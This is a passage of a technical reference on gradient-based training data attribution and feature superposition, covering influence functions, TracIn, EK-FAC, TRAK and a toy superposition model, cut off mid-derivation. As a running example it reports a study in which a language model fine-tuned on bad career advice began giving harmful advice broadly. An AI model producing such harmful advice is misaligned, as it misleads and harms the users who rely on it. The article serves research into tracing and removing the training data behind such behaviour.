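# Accuracy of gradient-based training data attribution under feature superposition

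## What are training data attribution and feature superposition?

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much each contributed to a chosen behaviour of a machine learning model. Gradient-based methods compare the parameter changes that different examples would produce, which avoids retraining the model for every example. Feature superposition is the hypothesis that a neural network represents more properties of its input than its layers have dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping directions. Because gradients pass through these shared directions, gradient-based methods may credit an example about one property for behaviour related to another.

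Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a small dataset), and the model begins to give harmful advice on subjects the dataset never covered. The developer wants to know which examples caused this. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a case in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, collected ten answers to each, and had a second language model grade every answer from 0 to 9. About 45% of the answers scored below 3, the cut-off for "misaligned", while the original model's answers very rarely did. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad training to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Since all 5,900 examples are bad advice, filtering for bad advice would not show whether they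 contributed equally to the misalignment.

Attribution starts from a query, the quantity whose training origin the developer wants to find. Gradient-based methods require it to be a single number that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. A common choice is the loss on one answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The choice matters because an answer has a topic, a length and a style as well as a harmful message, and its loss depends on all of them. Paulo and colleagues tried to isolate the harmful part. They sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model and weighted each answer by its grade minus the average grade for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers then count with opposite signs, and whatever they have in common, such as being written in English, largely cancels.

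The gradient of a quantity lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the quantity changes as that parameter increases. A basic training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of an example's loss. If the query is also a loss and its gradient points in a similar direction, the same step lowers the query too. If the two gradients are at right angles, a very small step barely changes the query. The dot product of the gradients measures this agreement, and gradient-based scores are refinements of it. Influence functions add a correction for the curvature of the loss. Paulo and colleagues computed scores with this correction, using an approximation called EK-FAC, and without it, using only the cosine of the angle between gradients.

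### Checking a ranking by retraining

A training example's contribution is defined as how much the model's behavior on the query changes when the model is retrained from the same starting point without that example. Doing this for one example at a time is called leave-one-out retraining. It would take 5,900 further fine-tuning runs in the career-advice case, and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models.

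Leave-one-out retraining has problems besides the compute it requires. Training is partly random, in the order of the examples and sometimes in the starting values of the parameters, and the effect of one example can be smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data. For this reason, *Small edits, large models* (2026), which traces model behaviour to individual Wikipedia-related documents, repeats its attribution with five random seeds, after pilot work suggested that single-seed scores contain noise that the method's own checks miss. Redundant examples are also hard to score. If two examples have the same effect on the model, removing either one may change nothing, in which case leave-one-out retraining gives both a score near zero even though the pair was decisive.

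Removing many examples together avoids some of this. Paulo and colleagues ranked their career-advice examples, removed a fifth of them and retrained, using twelve combinations of starting values and data order for each condition. Removing a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate from 45%. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The examples therefore differ in their effects, and the scores captured some of that difference. But a drop of five points leaves most of the misaligned behaviour in place, so we shouldn't expect deleting a handful of examples to repair the model.

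Removing the top and bottom of a ranking tests only its ends, so to test the middle, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score, cut the list into tenths and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the top tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the bottom tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate fell overall from the top tenth to the bottom, though not at every step. Part of this decline may reflect how well the models learned the career-advice task itself. When they trained on only the lowest-scoring fifth, bad answers within the career domain also fell, from about 95% to just under 80%.

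For comparisons between methods, many researchers use the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. It works as follows:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the actual output $f(S_j)$, the value of the query in that model.
3. Predict the same output by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset, $g(S_j) = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i$.
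4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the actual and the predicted values, and average it over many queries.

Suppose four examples have scores 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the subsets are the first and fourth, the second and third, and the third and fourth. Adding the scores in each subset gives predicted outputs of 5, 3 and 1. If retraining gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the method has ranked the first subset correctly but swapped the other two, and the rank correlation is 0.5. A perfect ordering would give 1, and scores unrelated to the outcome would average about 0.

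The measure depends only on order, so understating every effect by half does not lower a method's score. It also assumes that effects add up, which is false when two examples are redundant. Park and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 500 retrained models. That takes too much compute for most large language models, so studies of them tend to rely on group removal during fine-tuning. This reference uses "counterfactual accuracy" to mean how well scores predict the result of retraining on altered data, which both kinds of test measure.

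### Features, directions and the toy model

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of $m$ numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". There is no agreed definition more precise than that, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without firmly committing to any. The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Word embeddings, the vectors with which language models represent words, gave early support to this idea. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

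In this picture, the activation vector is a sum, $h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. We can read feature $i$ from $h$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$. If all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly $x_i$. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ such directions. If a layer represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The reading of one feature then also includes a contribution from every active feature whose direction overlaps with its own, an effect known as interference.

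Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement unprompted. Their toy model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input is a list of $n$ artificial features. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

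$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features designated as more important.

The matrix $W^\top W$ captures the full geometry of the feature directions. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of directions $W_i$ and $W_j$, so the diagonal shows how strongly the network represents each feature and the other entries show how much the features overlap. With twenty features, five dimensions and dense inputs, the trained network represented the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. As Elhage and colleagues made the inputs sparser, the network represented more features, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more crowded arrangements.

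With five features in two dimensions and inputs that are zero 90% of the time, the feature directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of about 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of about −0.81. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and the last four are interference. ReLU removes the negative readings without changing the true reading. An offset of −0.31 removes the two small positive readings but also reduces the true reading to 0.69.

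*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows why sparsity matters with an even smaller example. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and independently active with probability $p$, share a single dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is active, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active, because they cancel and both readings are wrong. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the total expected error is $2p^2$. Storing only one feature perfectly gives an expected error of $p$, so sharing the dimension is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. This advantage depends on reading $h$ nonlinearly. The best linear reading of either feature recovers only half of its variance, no matter how sparse the features are.

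### How far trained networks fit the picture

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from toy models to real networks, and later evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that each respond to many unrelated word sequences, while a sum of a few of them picks out one compound such as "social security". In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as the presence of Python code. They interpreted the early-layer pattern as superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that the neurons might instead be responding to combinations of finer features, and that the study did not identify more features than neurons.

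A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition, since rotating a set of perpendicular directions by 45 degrees also gives every neuron a mixture while the features stay perfectly separate. Shi and colleagues propose counting the features that a stated method can read back from a layer to a stated accuracy, then dividing by the number of dimensions. A result above 1 would be direct evidence of superposition. They found no such measurement for any trained network in the literature they surveyed, and they leave open whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one. Some features also do not correspond to a single direction. For example, days of the week and months of the year appear to lie on circles in certain language models.

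Researchers can read the toy model's feature directions directly from $W$, but they have to estimate those of a language model, and errors in the estimates affect any claim about overlap. An estimated vector that is taken to represent a concept is called a concept direction. Two tools for finding concept directions appear throughout the literature.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations. The researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the activations at some layer, and fits a linear rule whose weights serve as the direction. What the probe detects depends on the contrasting texts. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians may pick up political content in general if the contrasting texts contain only the names of people who are not politicians. A successful probe shows that the information is present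 in the activations, but testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which often has many times more entries than the layer has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes or limits the number of entries used. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate an entry and give it a name, such as "insecure code". One dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million entries, but the size is chosen before training and is not a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues also report that dictionaries whose directions stayed frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on three standard quality scores. An entry with a convincing name may therefore be a poor guide to what the model represents.

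### Two meanings of wrong credit

A developer who says an attribution method credited the wrong examples may mean one of two things. The scores may have low counterfactual accuracy, meaning they fail to predict what happens when the model is retrained. Or they may predict this well, but the top-scored examples lack the property the developer asked about. Here, relevance means whether highly scored examples contain that property. A developer can judge relevance by reading the examples or comparing them with labels, without training anything.

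A better detector of bad advice is not necessarily better at choosing which training examples to remove. Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad advice, and compared EK-FAC scores with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. Given one bad and one good example at random, WildGuard ranked the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, against 91.71% for EK-FAC. But EK-FAC was at least as good at choosing which examples to remove. The paper describes the two filters as equally effective in one sentence and EK-FAC as better in the next, so the weaker reading is safer. The result was clearer on the dataset made up entirely of bad advice, where removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, while removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it.

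Conversely, Park and colleagues found that methods based on similarity between a model's internal representations often return examples that look compelling, but that these methods could not meaningfully predict the effects of retraining in their experiments with image and language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a form of attribution that retrieves the training data a model represents most similarly to its output, and states that it makes no claim about training influence. This kind of attribution can help someone find related documents, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which training data to delete.

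Much of the published criticism of gradient-based attribution concerns relevance. Kowal and colleagues collect findings that the most influential examples tend to share words with the query rather than meaning, and that keyword search can match or beat influence-based methods at locating the source of a fact. They treat this word overlap as a bias to remove, and it does hinder a user who wants to understand sycophancy or harmful advice in general. But word overlap alone does not show that a score is false. A model may well have learned its answer from text with the same wording, in which case retraining without that text would change the answer and the score would be correct.

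Suppose sound advice about cover letters ranks near the top of the developer's list of suspects in the mixed dataset. Inspecting the examples can't show whether their scores are right, so the developer has to retrain the model without them. If harmful answers become rarer, the scores were right and the model did learn harmful behavior from sound advice; if they stay as frequent, the scores were wrong. Superposition could produce either outcome. A training step on cover letters might strengthen a harmful feature whose direction overlaps with theirs, or the score might reflect an overlap whose effect is canceled by the rest of training. Cross-feature credit, the part of an example's score that comes only from such overlap, reflects a real effect in the first case and is an attribution error in the second.

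## How do influence functions and single-step gradient methods assign credit?

Suppose the developer takes the trained model, runs one more training step on a single cover-letter example, and measures the query again. A single-step gradient score predicts how much the query will have changed. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters, $q(\theta)$ for the query and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on training example $z$. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(z,\theta)$. If the step is small, we can treat the query as a straight line between the two points, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

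$$q(\theta') - q(\theta) \approx \nabla q(\theta) \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta \, \nabla q(\theta) \cdot \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The last expression is the score. In this reference, a positive score always means that training on the example raises the query. Examples that teach a harmful answer therefore get positive scores if the query is the answer's log-probability, and negative scores if the query is its loss, because learning the answer lowers its loss. Papers use both signs, and some measure the effect of leaving an example out, so anyone comparing them has to check what a positive score means in each.

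The expansion drops terms proportional to $\eta^2$, which matters little for one step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps while training a small digit classifier, and found a correlation of 0.978. Because the score describes only one step, it is harder to explain a model's behaviour, which comes from many thousands of them.

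### From one step to a training run

TracIn, introduced by Garima and colleagues, adds up the effects of an example over the whole of training. In its ideal form, the developer measures the query before and after every step and assigns the change to the example used in that step. If each step uses one example, the assigned amounts add up exactly to the total change in the query over training. But the developer must choose the query before training begins, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of single-example steps and plain gradient descent unrealistic. With a batch of $b$ examples, there is no obvious way to divide the exact change among them. The first-order approximation avoids this problem because the batch gradient is an average, so each example can receive $1/b$ of its own dot product.

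The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training. With checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ and learning rates $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$, the score is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla q(\theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z,\theta_i)$$

The checkpoint shortcut treats each example as if training had used it once between checkpoints, and it takes the gradients at the next checkpoint instead of when the example was used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also matters. On the digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint, because gradients had become small by the end.

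The main test of TracIn was finding mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after 10% of the training images had been given wrong labels. Each method ranked the training images by how strongly each image affected its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the same part of the influence-function ranking contained less than half. Both methods used only the last layer of the network. The test shows that TracIn is good at finding outliers, but gives little evidence about whether its scores predict the results of retraining.

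Many studies replace the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which divides out their lengths. Without this, an example with an unusually long gradient can rank near the top for many unrelated queries. But a long gradient also moves the model further, so the cosine no longer estimates the effect of a training step. According to *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024), dividing by length favours examples that change the loss on the query a lot relative to the model's loss overall.

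Another adjustment accounts for the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared values, $V_j$. If we ignore momentum and the example's own effect on $V_j$, one step changes the query by about

$$-\eta \sum_j \frac{1}{\sqrt{V_j}} \, \frac{\partial q}{\partial \theta_j} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

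Parameters whose gradients are usually large then count for less. Chang and colleagues divide both gradients by $\sqrt{V_j}$, so each product is divided by $V_j$. This correction is stronger than the optimiser's, and they point out that it roughly corrects for curvature, which influence functions account for and single-step scores don't.

### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates where training would have ended if an example had carried slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the technique decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. They start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average training loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. They then add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to example $z$, so that the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$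 minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The derivation has four steps:

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. For small $\epsilon$ the new minimum lies close to the old one. Writing $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ and keeping only the largest terms gives $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$.
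3. The old parameters were also at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$. Solving for the change gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
4. Multiplying by the gradient of the query and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence:

$$I(z,q) = -\nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

An example normally has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing it means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The predicted change in the query is then $-I(z,q)/n$.

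The influence function formula is the single-step score with $H^{-1}$ in place of the learning rate. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves upward in each direction around the minimum. Moving the parameters in a high-curvature direction quickly raises the loss on other examples, whose gradients then push the parameters back. In a low-curvature direction these opposing gradients are small, so the same push moves the minimum much further. The inverse Hessian therefore shrinks the gradient's components in high-curvature directions and enlarges those in low-curvature ones.

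Koh and Liang show why the inverse Hessian matters with a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 therefore seems to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. Including it gives many of those images harmful scores, because for this model they are so unlike the test image that training on them lowers the predicted probability that the test image is a 7.

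They also compared the scores with the effects of actually removing examples. For logistic regression on all ten digits, predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. For the network, they removed each example and continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps, so the result doesn't show how well the scores predict the outcome of retraining from scratch.

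### A case where the two methods disagree

Suppose a model with two parameters is at a minimum of its training loss, where the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. The gradient of the query is $(1, 1)$. The loss gradient is $(-3, 0)$ for example A and $(0, -1)$ for example B.

With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A raises the query by $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ and a step on B raises it by $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The influence function divides by the curvatures instead, giving $3/10 = 0.3$ for A and $1/0.5 = 2$ for B. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, removing B would lower the query by about 0.002, and removing A by about 0.0003.

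| Score | Example A | Example B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, learning rate 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |
| Influence function | 0.3 | 2 | B |
| Influence function, damping of 10 | 0.15 | 0.095 | A |

Both rankings are right, but for different amounts of training. Suppose we restart gradient descent from the minimum with a little extra weight on one example. Let $r_t$ be the resulting change in the parameters after $t$ steps, per unit of extra weight. It starts at zero and follows

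$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\, r_t - \eta \nabla L(z)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last term is the push from the example, and $-\eta H r_t$ is the pull back from the training data as a whole. For A, the two balance as soon as the first step is over, so its effect on the query reaches 0.3 and stays there. For B, the pull is weak, and the effect grows from 0.1 to 0.195, 0.285 and 0.371. B overtakes A on the fourth step and eventually approaches 2. The single-step score is the start of this sequence, and the influence function is its limit.

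### Damping and cheaper curvature

A neural network's Hessian usually has directions with almost no curvature, and before training has converged it can also have directions with negative curvature. Influence functions divide by the curvature in each direction, so near-zero curvature produces enormous scores and negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution. Damping replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, which adds a positive $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving away from their current values.

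Damping can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, B ranks above A until $\lambda$ reaches 4.25, after which A ranks higher. As $\lambda$ grows, $H + \lambda I$ becomes nearly proportional to the identity matrix, and the ranking approaches the single-step one. Two researchers computing influence scores for the same model can therefore disagree because they chose different values of $\lambda$.

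The larger practical obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion parameters. Inverting a matrix also takes computation proportional to the cube of its width. Koh and Liang avoid forming the Hessian by computing $H^{-1}\nabla q$ with an iterative procedure that needs only Hessian-vector products. They then reuse the result for every training example.

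Later methods mostly replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, but it is still far too large to store.

To make the curvature matrix manageable, EK-FAC, the approximation behind the career-advice scores, first treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature that involves two layers at once. Within a linear layer, the gradient at one position in the text is the product of the layer's input activations and the gradient arriving at its output. EK-FAC assumes that these two are uncorrelated, which splits the layer's curvature matrix into two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has almost 17 million rows, while each of the small ones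 has 4,096. EK-FAC then keeps the directions that the small matrices supply but re-estimates the curvature along each. One of the small matrices describes how the input activations vary together, so preconditioning also affects how much overlapping features contribute to each other's scores.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this approximation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to scale influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They report accuracy similar to older estimators, with an inverse-Hessian step that runs orders of magnitude faster. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to models trained in two stages, pretraining and then fine-tuning, using a separate damped matrix for each stage.

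### Shrinking the gradients with random projections

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside their retraining measure, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces it from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand. Dot products between the compressed gradients stay close to the original dot products with high probability, and the curvature matrix becomes small enough to invert directly.

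TRAK also treats the trained network as linear in its parameters near their final values. This turns attribution into a problem about logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good approximation to leave-one-out retraining. For one trained model, the score of example $i$ is

$$\phi_q^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

Here $\phi_q$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the query and training example $i$, $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. The gradients are of the log-odds of the correct answer, so a positive score again means that training on the example raises those log-odds for the query. An example that the model already answers correctly with near certainty gets almost no credit, because its loss gradient is close to zero.

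The full method averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. On image classifiers and a small language model, Park and colleagues found that it predicted the results of retraining about as well as methods that needed over 100 times as much computation, and clearly better than TracIn and earlier influence-function estimators. Some of that advantage comes from the averaging, which a developer with only one trained model can't do.

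TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, combines several of these corrections. It divides each loss gradient by $\sqrt{V_j}$, projects the result to 65,536 dimensions, corrects for curvature and scales the vector to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors. Since TrackStar uses loss gradients without a minus sign, a positive score means that the query's loss falls and the log-probability of the answer rises. A developer can store one vector per training example and reuse it for later queries. This let Chang and colleagues score a pretraining set of 365 million passages for a model with eight billion parameters.

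TrackStar's curvature matrix comes mostly from the gradients of the queries, with a weight of 90% or 99%, and the rest comes from the training data. Without the query gradients, the top results tended to resemble the prompt template that the queries shared. Including them gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, which helps a user looking for the source of one particular fact. But the derivation from a reweighted training loss doesn't justify including them, so the scores are harder to interpret as predictions about retraining.

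### Models that have not finished training

The influence function relies on several assumptions that don't hold for neural networks. It estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating from a tiny change in that example's weight in the training loss, and summing scores for a group extrapolates further. For logistic regression, a correction can account for the size of the removed example's own effect, but Park and colleagues left it out of TRAK after finding that it made little difference. However, removing a fifth of a dataset changes the model far more than removing one example, and Koh and Liang left open how to handle changes that large.

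The derivation also requires training to have reached a minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ isn't zero in the third step and the parameters would keep moving even with unchanged data. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general formula with a term for this movement, but existing methods and the paper's main experiments omit the term.

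Wei and colleagues suggest judging gradient-based scores against further training instead of retraining from scratch. They reason that someone who downloads a finished model can't recover how each example contributed to it, but can measure how sensitive the model is to each example in further training. Both kinds of score can be derived from further training. Approximating the training loss as linear and penalising changes to the parameters gives the single-step score, and adding the loss's curvature gives the damped influence function.

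Their experiments covered four tabular datasets with small networks, CIFAR-10 with an image classifier, and a sentiment dataset with BERT, an early language model. For each dataset, they chose 50 or 100 training examples and continued training, leaving out one at a time. To make the measured effect depend less on when the left-out example would have appeared, they subtracted a small multiple of its loss from the loss on every batch. They repeated each run with 100 random seeds, averaged the results, and subtracted the average effect across the left-out examples. They used cosine similarity to compare these measured effects with each method's scores.

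The single-step dot product was among the closest matches at first, but became less accurate with further training, at a rate that varied by dataset. Influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved, but within the training that Wei and colleagues ran, they never matched the single-step method at its best. The dot product generally did better than the cosine, as we would expect, since the derivation doesn't involve dividing by gradient length.

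EK-FAC did worse than one of the iterative solvers on three of the tabular datasets and at least as well on the other three datasets. TRAK, restricted to a single model, approximated further training poorly. All the methods did much worse on the image and text datasets than on the tabular ones, and Wei and colleagues say the image and text scores may not resemble further training at all.

The two-parameter example predicts the single-step score's early lead, but it also predicts that influence functions should win after enough training, which these experiments did not show. Either the runs were too short or the curvature approximations were too crude, and the results don't show which. The results also don't contradict Park and colleagues, who retrained from scratch on random halves of the data and used several models to compute their scores. That kind of test is more relevant to someone planning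 to delete data and retrain, while someone planning a short round of extra fine-tuning has better reason to use the simple dot product.

### Random runs and flat directions

The derivation also assumes that training on the same data always produces the same model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) instead treats the trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution then means predicting how this distribution changes when the training data change.

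A method could predict the average effect of removing an example perfectly and still show almost no correlation with leave-one-out results from a single pair of runs. Suppose removing an example shifts the average value of the query by 0.001, while individual runs differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.1. Making the statistical error as small as the effect would then take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that low correlations with leave-one-out retraining don't prove influence functions either wrong or right. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, agreement rose as they averaged over more seeds, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20.

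A training example can affect how much predictions vary between training runs, as well as their average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another point made predictions vary much more between runs but barely moved the average, so an ordinary influence ranking would miss it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a reason to use influence functions without assuming a single best set of parameters. Unrolled differentiation follows a small change in an example's weight through every step of training, as the recursion in the two-parameter example does. They prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the influence function plus a leftover part in directions where the loss is completely flat. The ordinary inverse doesn't exist when there are flat directions, so they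 use the pseudoinverse, which ignores those directions. The leftover part depends on the history of the training run, and influence functions can't capture it.

On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The leftover part hardly mattered because the query's gradient had almost no component in the flat directions. The proof requires the learning rate to shrink appropriately, training to settle into a local minimum, the example's gradient to have no component in the flat directions, and the remaining curvatures to stay away from zero. These conditions are weaker than requiring a unique minimum, but a language model that stops training while its loss is still falling does not meet them.

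### Influence that changes during training

An ordinary influence function gives each example one score, computed at the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example can help a query at one stage and harm it at another. To measure influence during training, they use a version that doesn't require inverting the Hessian. They sample many parameter settings near a checkpoint, record the example's loss and the query's value at each one, and take the negative covariance between the two. If the query is also a loss, and the two losses tend to be low at the same settings, the score is negative, and more weight on the example should lower the query's loss.

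Their theory predicts large changes when a model switches from one solution to another. Suppose the sampled settings fall into two groups, with a fraction $\pi$ in the old solution and $1-\pi$ in the new one. The switch adds the following term to the influence:

$$-\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_z^{\text{old}} - \mu_z^{\text{new}})\,(\mu_q^{\text{old}} - \mu_q^{\text{new}})$$

Each $\mu$ is the average of either the example's loss or the query within one group. The term is largest when the groups are equal in size, where $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25, and is zero once the switch is complete. It can outweigh the influence within each group and reverse the sign of the overall influence.

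Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Training on "dog" helps with "sparrow" in the first stage, since both are animals, but hurts in the second, when the network has to tell them apart. Leave-one-out retraining produced a similar pattern over time. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak.

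In the Pythia language models, Lee and colleagues found that opening and closing brackets and similar marks helped the model learn one another very early in training, but soon had the opposite effect. The influence between tokens that repeat earlier patterns in the text began to grow after about 128 steps, kept growing for roughly the next 30,000 and then declined. These are estimates of influence at each checkpoint, not results of retraining Pythia. In a separate small language model, however, they gave such patterns extra weight at different times. The model learned to continue repeated patterns sooner when the extra weight came as that ability was starting to form than when it came earlier.

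TracIn and other methods that add up scores over training can miss influence that changes sign. If "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow" by 3 units in one stage and raises it by 3 in the next, the total is zero. That total may correctly describe the cumulative effect, but it doesn't show that the example mattered in both stages. A score from the final checkpoint alone may reflect only the later, harmful stage. The theory behind these stages describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues list its connection to ordinary gradient descent as the main theoretical gap in their work.

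## How can overlapping features send credit to the wrong training examples?

Nearly every score described so far starts from a dot product between the query's gradient and a training example's gradient. In a single linear layer, this dot product is the product of two factors, and overlapping features affect it through one of them. Garima and colleagues derived this factorization, and Shi and colleagues review the geometry of overlapping directions. The argument connecting that geometry to training credit is this report's own, as are the numerical examples.

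### The gradient of one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input activations $h$ by a weight matrix $M$ to produce outputs $y = Mh$. Changing $M$ affects the loss only through $y$. Let $\delta_z$ be the gradient of the loss on example $z$ with respect to $y$, known as the backward error signal. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ multiplies input $b$ and adds the result to output $a$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is the product of error signal $a$ and input $b$. The query has its own input $h_q$ and its own backward signal $\delta_q$, the gradient of $q$ with respect to $y$. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up gives

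$$\nabla q \cdot \nabla L = \sum_{a,b} \delta_{q,a}\, h_{q,b}\, \delta_{z,a}\, h_{z,b} = (\delta_q \cdot \delta_z)(h_q \cdot h_z)$$

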